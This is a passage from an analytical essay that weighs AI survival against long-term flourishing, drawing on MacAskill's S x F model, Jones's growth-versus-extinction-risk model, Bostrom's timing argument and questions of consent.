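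A higher risk of catastrophe could also go with a better chance of flourishing. A reader argued that competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI but has also driven much of human progress. A world under a single ruler might be safer but still turn out worse. MacAskill accepted much of the historical point but doubted that it would hold after AGI, when societies may no longer differ in how fast they make scientific and economic progress. Forethought also notes that if powerful AI needs less computing power than we think, dangerous systems could arrive sooner, but the same computing power could support more value in the long run. It thinks worlds saved from catastrophe will probably be worse than average, but calls this debatable.

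### Futures worse than extinction

The model assumes that F is positive. If the average future were worse than extinction, raising S would do harm. A reader gave two reasons to take this possibility seriously: the suffering of wild animals and the possibility that people will create digital minds that suffer. MacAskill expects wild animals to be a tiny part of the future population because digital minds could live on energy that never reaches Earth. The sun produces about 2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. This addresses the concern about wild animals, but it makes the welfare of digital minds more important.

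F can also be positive on average but negative in the worlds we save from catastrophe. Suppose the well-run world in Forethought's example were instead worth 23% and the badly run one −3%. Their average is still 10%, but after we prevent a catastrophe, the expected value of the future is 0.95 × −3% + 0.05 × 23% = −1.7%. By this calculation, preventing the catastrophe made things worse.

Risks of astronomical suffering ("s-risks") affect F in this model, so work to prevent them counts as work on flourishing. MacAskill suspects that creating more good is generally a higher priority than preventing such suffering, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great suffering, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. In draft work he gives suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. Someone who gives suffering much more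 weight could accept the S × F formula and still conclude that preventing s-risks is the higher priority.

The possibility of a bad future makes improving F seem safer than raising S. But a particular policy, such as giving digital minds full rights, may not improve F. Preventing extinction has a more predictable result, though that result may not be good.

### Could the outcome already be settled?

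Suppose a campaigner gives a bill a 50% chance of passing a city council. If the council members are undecided, a few conversations might change the result. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already decided, the same conversations will probably achieve nothing. A campaigner who doesn't know what the mayor decided may give the bill a 50% chance in both cases.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) applies this idea to the future. A 10% chance of flourishing could mean that our civilisation might still either flourish or fall short. It could also mean that the outcome is already fixed, and that we are about 90% confident it will fall short and 10% confident it will flourish, whatever we do.

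The model describes effort in terms of odds. One unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount whatever the starting point, which changes the probability most when it is near 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%. If p is the true chance of success, the effect of a little effort is proportional to p × (1 − p). We don't know p, so we take an average:

expected effect ∝ m × (1 − m) − variance of p

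where m is our average estimate of p, and the variance measures how widely our possible values of p are spread. If we are certain that p is 10%, the result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that p is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 82%. The average is still 10%, but the result falls to 0.032, a drop of 64%. If p can only be 0% or 100%, the result is zero and effort is useless.

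Forethought's best guess is a drop of about 60% for flourishing. It expects a smaller drop for survival, partly because nuclear near misses are evidence that survival was never guaranteed. Overall, work on survival looks about twice as good, relative to work on flourishing, as it did before.

We can apply this to MacAskill's numbers if we treat F as the chance of a mostly-great future and assume that effort affects the odds of survival and flourishing equally. Before the adjustment, work on flourishing is worth (1 − F) ÷ (1 − S) = 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times as much as work on survival. The adjustment halves this to about 2.3. Work on flourishing still comes out ahead, but a modest difference in tractability could reverse that.

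This model is speculative too. It assumes that effort has the same effect on the odds whether the task is nearly hopeless or nearly complete. A commenter on *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* objected that futures differ by many orders of magnitude, from a billion years of life on Earth to the settlement of many galaxies, so a single threshold for success leaves out most of what is at stake. Forethought regards a factor of two as small given the other uncertainties. It suggests favouring work on survival or flourishing that succeeds in worlds where the other is likely.

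### How much risk is faster growth worth?

People who work on survival or flourishing usually try to raise one without lowering the other. But a decision to build advanced AI might raise F and lower S. In the S × F model, lowering S from 0.8 to 0.5 would be worthwhile if it raised F from 0.1 to more than 0.16, since 0.8 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.16 both equal 0.08. The chance of catastrophe would then rise by 30 percentage points, and the future could still fall far short of its potential even if we survived.

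The economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice using income and lifespan instead of the value of the long-term future. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. He made up the risk for illustration. People should keep using the AI as long as

growth per year > risk per year × value of a year of life

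where the value of a year of life is in years of average consumption. For Americans today it is about 6, because they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. The gain from another year of AI is therefore 0.10 and the loss is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them in terms of consumption. They should stop when the value reaches 10.

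How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption becomes less useful as people get richer. Economists measure it with a number called gamma (γ). When consumption doubles, the benefit of an extra dollar halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2.

- With γ = 1, the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption. To go from 6 to 10, consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
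- With γ = 2, the value is 7 × consumption − 1, if today's consumption counts as 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%, after 4.5 years and a total risk of about 4%.

If the yearly risk were 2%, the first year's loss would be 0.12, more than the gain of 0.10, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right.

Jones also considers a one-time risk when AI is launched. The table shows the highest risk worth taking when AI brings either 10% growth or a "singularity" with infinite consumption. In two of the columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

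| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit that even infinite consumption can't exceed, which is why the singularity adds so little in the lower rows. Longer lives make much more difference because extra years don't lose their value in the same way. Those years can also be compared directly with the years people would lose in a catastrophe.

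Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ = 2 and a singularity, more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lifespans don't change, because more future life is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would also live longer.

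These are not forecasts, and they depend on inputs that nobody knows. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it would also prevent everything humanity might have done later. For them, the acceptable risk would be lower than the table shows.

### Counting only people alive today

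Longer lives are also central to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and never building superintelligence would mean giving up a chance to prevent some of those deaths.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view here, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

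(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The size of the medical benefit drives this result. If people could expect only 60 years after a safe launch, the limit would be 33%, since 40 ÷ 60 is two-thirds.

The limit also depends on whether people value distant years as much as near ones. Suppose their yearly chance of dying is 1 in 40 without superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 with it. If they discount future years at 3%, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after a safe launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%.

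A launch may become safer with time. If another year of safety research cut the risk from 20% to 15%, waiting would raise a person's chance of living to benefit from 80% to about 83%, even after allowing for a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. If the following year cut the risk only from 15% to 14%, waiting again would lower that chance from 85% to about 84%. In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is usually less than ten years, but if the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice may be never to launch. For many inputs, he favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

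The answer changes if we take an impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later. Suppose a year's delay deprives 62 million people, roughly the number who die each year, of the chance of a much longer life. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost. If another 100 trillion people might live in the future, a cut of 0.00006 percentage points is enough, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile on the impersonal view.

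In the introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that a full answer to the paper's question would need other factors, including the impersonal view, which he left out. He adds in a reply to readers that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex ethics. He also accepts that existing people want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children.

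### What risk do people say they would accept?

The informal online poll in which most respondents said that disempowerment isn't doom also asked for the lowest p(doom) at which developing AGI would be unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, far below most of the limits in Jones's and Bostrom's models and below the 15% median that respondents gave for a catastrophe with mass loss of life.

Only five to seven people answered the question about acceptable risk, so the 1% is almost no evidence of public opinion. The answers also depended on what each person meant by doom. One respondent chose 80%, explaining that an AI that had taken power might still end poverty, factory farming and ageing. Someone who thinks of doom as extinction would need a much stronger reason to choose such a high number.

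Another participant rejected the question, saying it amounts to asking what share of the world's population one is willing to kill on average. This person argued that even a 0.01% chance of extinction means about 800,000 expected deaths, and that no hoped-for benefit would justify someone imposing that risk on their own initiative. The poll's author replied that billions of people will die without AGI and that AGI might prevent other catastrophes, then asked whether a 33% risk would be acceptable if the United Nations voted for it.

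The reply is right that refusing to build AGI could also lead to deaths. But the question about the United Nations is about who is entitled to make the decision, and we can't answer that by comparing numbers of deaths.

### Taking risks with other people's lives

Bostrom's comparison with surgery helps to explain why a person might want superintelligence despite the danger, but it doesn't show that an AI company may choose for everyone else. A patient can accept a dangerous operation for the sake of their own future, but a surgeon may not operate on someone who has refused, even with a 90% chance of success. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, complains that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone on whether Haggstrom will live to 65. He calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

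An average over the whole population can also hide disagreement about whether the risk is worth taking. Suppose safe superintelligence would give everyone 20 more years. For an 80-year-old who expects to live another 8 years, launching it increases life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 71%. For a 20-year-old who expects another 60 years, the limit is 25%. At a risk of 50%, a launch would necessarily affect both people, raising the older one's life expectancy and lowering the younger one's.

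Income has a similar effect in Jones's model. With γ = 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, a person with average US consumption should reject the AI, while someone with half as much should accept it. Poorer people accept the gamble partly because they are poor, and there are safer ways to reduce poverty than risking everyone's life. A ban may therefore be less unfair to them than this result suggests.

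Adding up gains and losses allows a large benefit for some people to outweigh the deaths of others. Forum critics of Bostrom's paper noticed that his simple model treats a 97% risk of killing everyone the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the plan monstrous. The gamble is fairer because everyone has a chance of benefiting, but people who never agreed to take part could still object.

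Consent can't mean that every person must agree, or a single objector could block any new medicine, power station or flight path. A permanent ban on AI couldn't get unanimous support either, and it would impose risks on sick people who hope for a cure. Societies handle smaller shared risks through laws, public debate and elections, and they can compensate people who are harmed. After extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, and no later election could reverse the decision. Children, future generations and animals can't give consent, so somebody would have to represent their interests.

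MacAskill recognises special obligations to people alive today, which generally favour work on survival, and he doesn't claim that we should maximise good outcomes whatever the means. Someone who accepts his estimates of S and F can therefore still object when a company takes more risk on everyone's behalf in the hope of a better future.

A high chance of flourishing doesn't show that the remaining risk is necessary. Suppose launching an advanced AI now has a 90% chance of leading to flourishing and a 10% chance of extinction, and two more years of research would cut the risk to 2%. Many people who would accept the 10% risk if there were no alternative could reasonably refuse it once they knew of a safer option.
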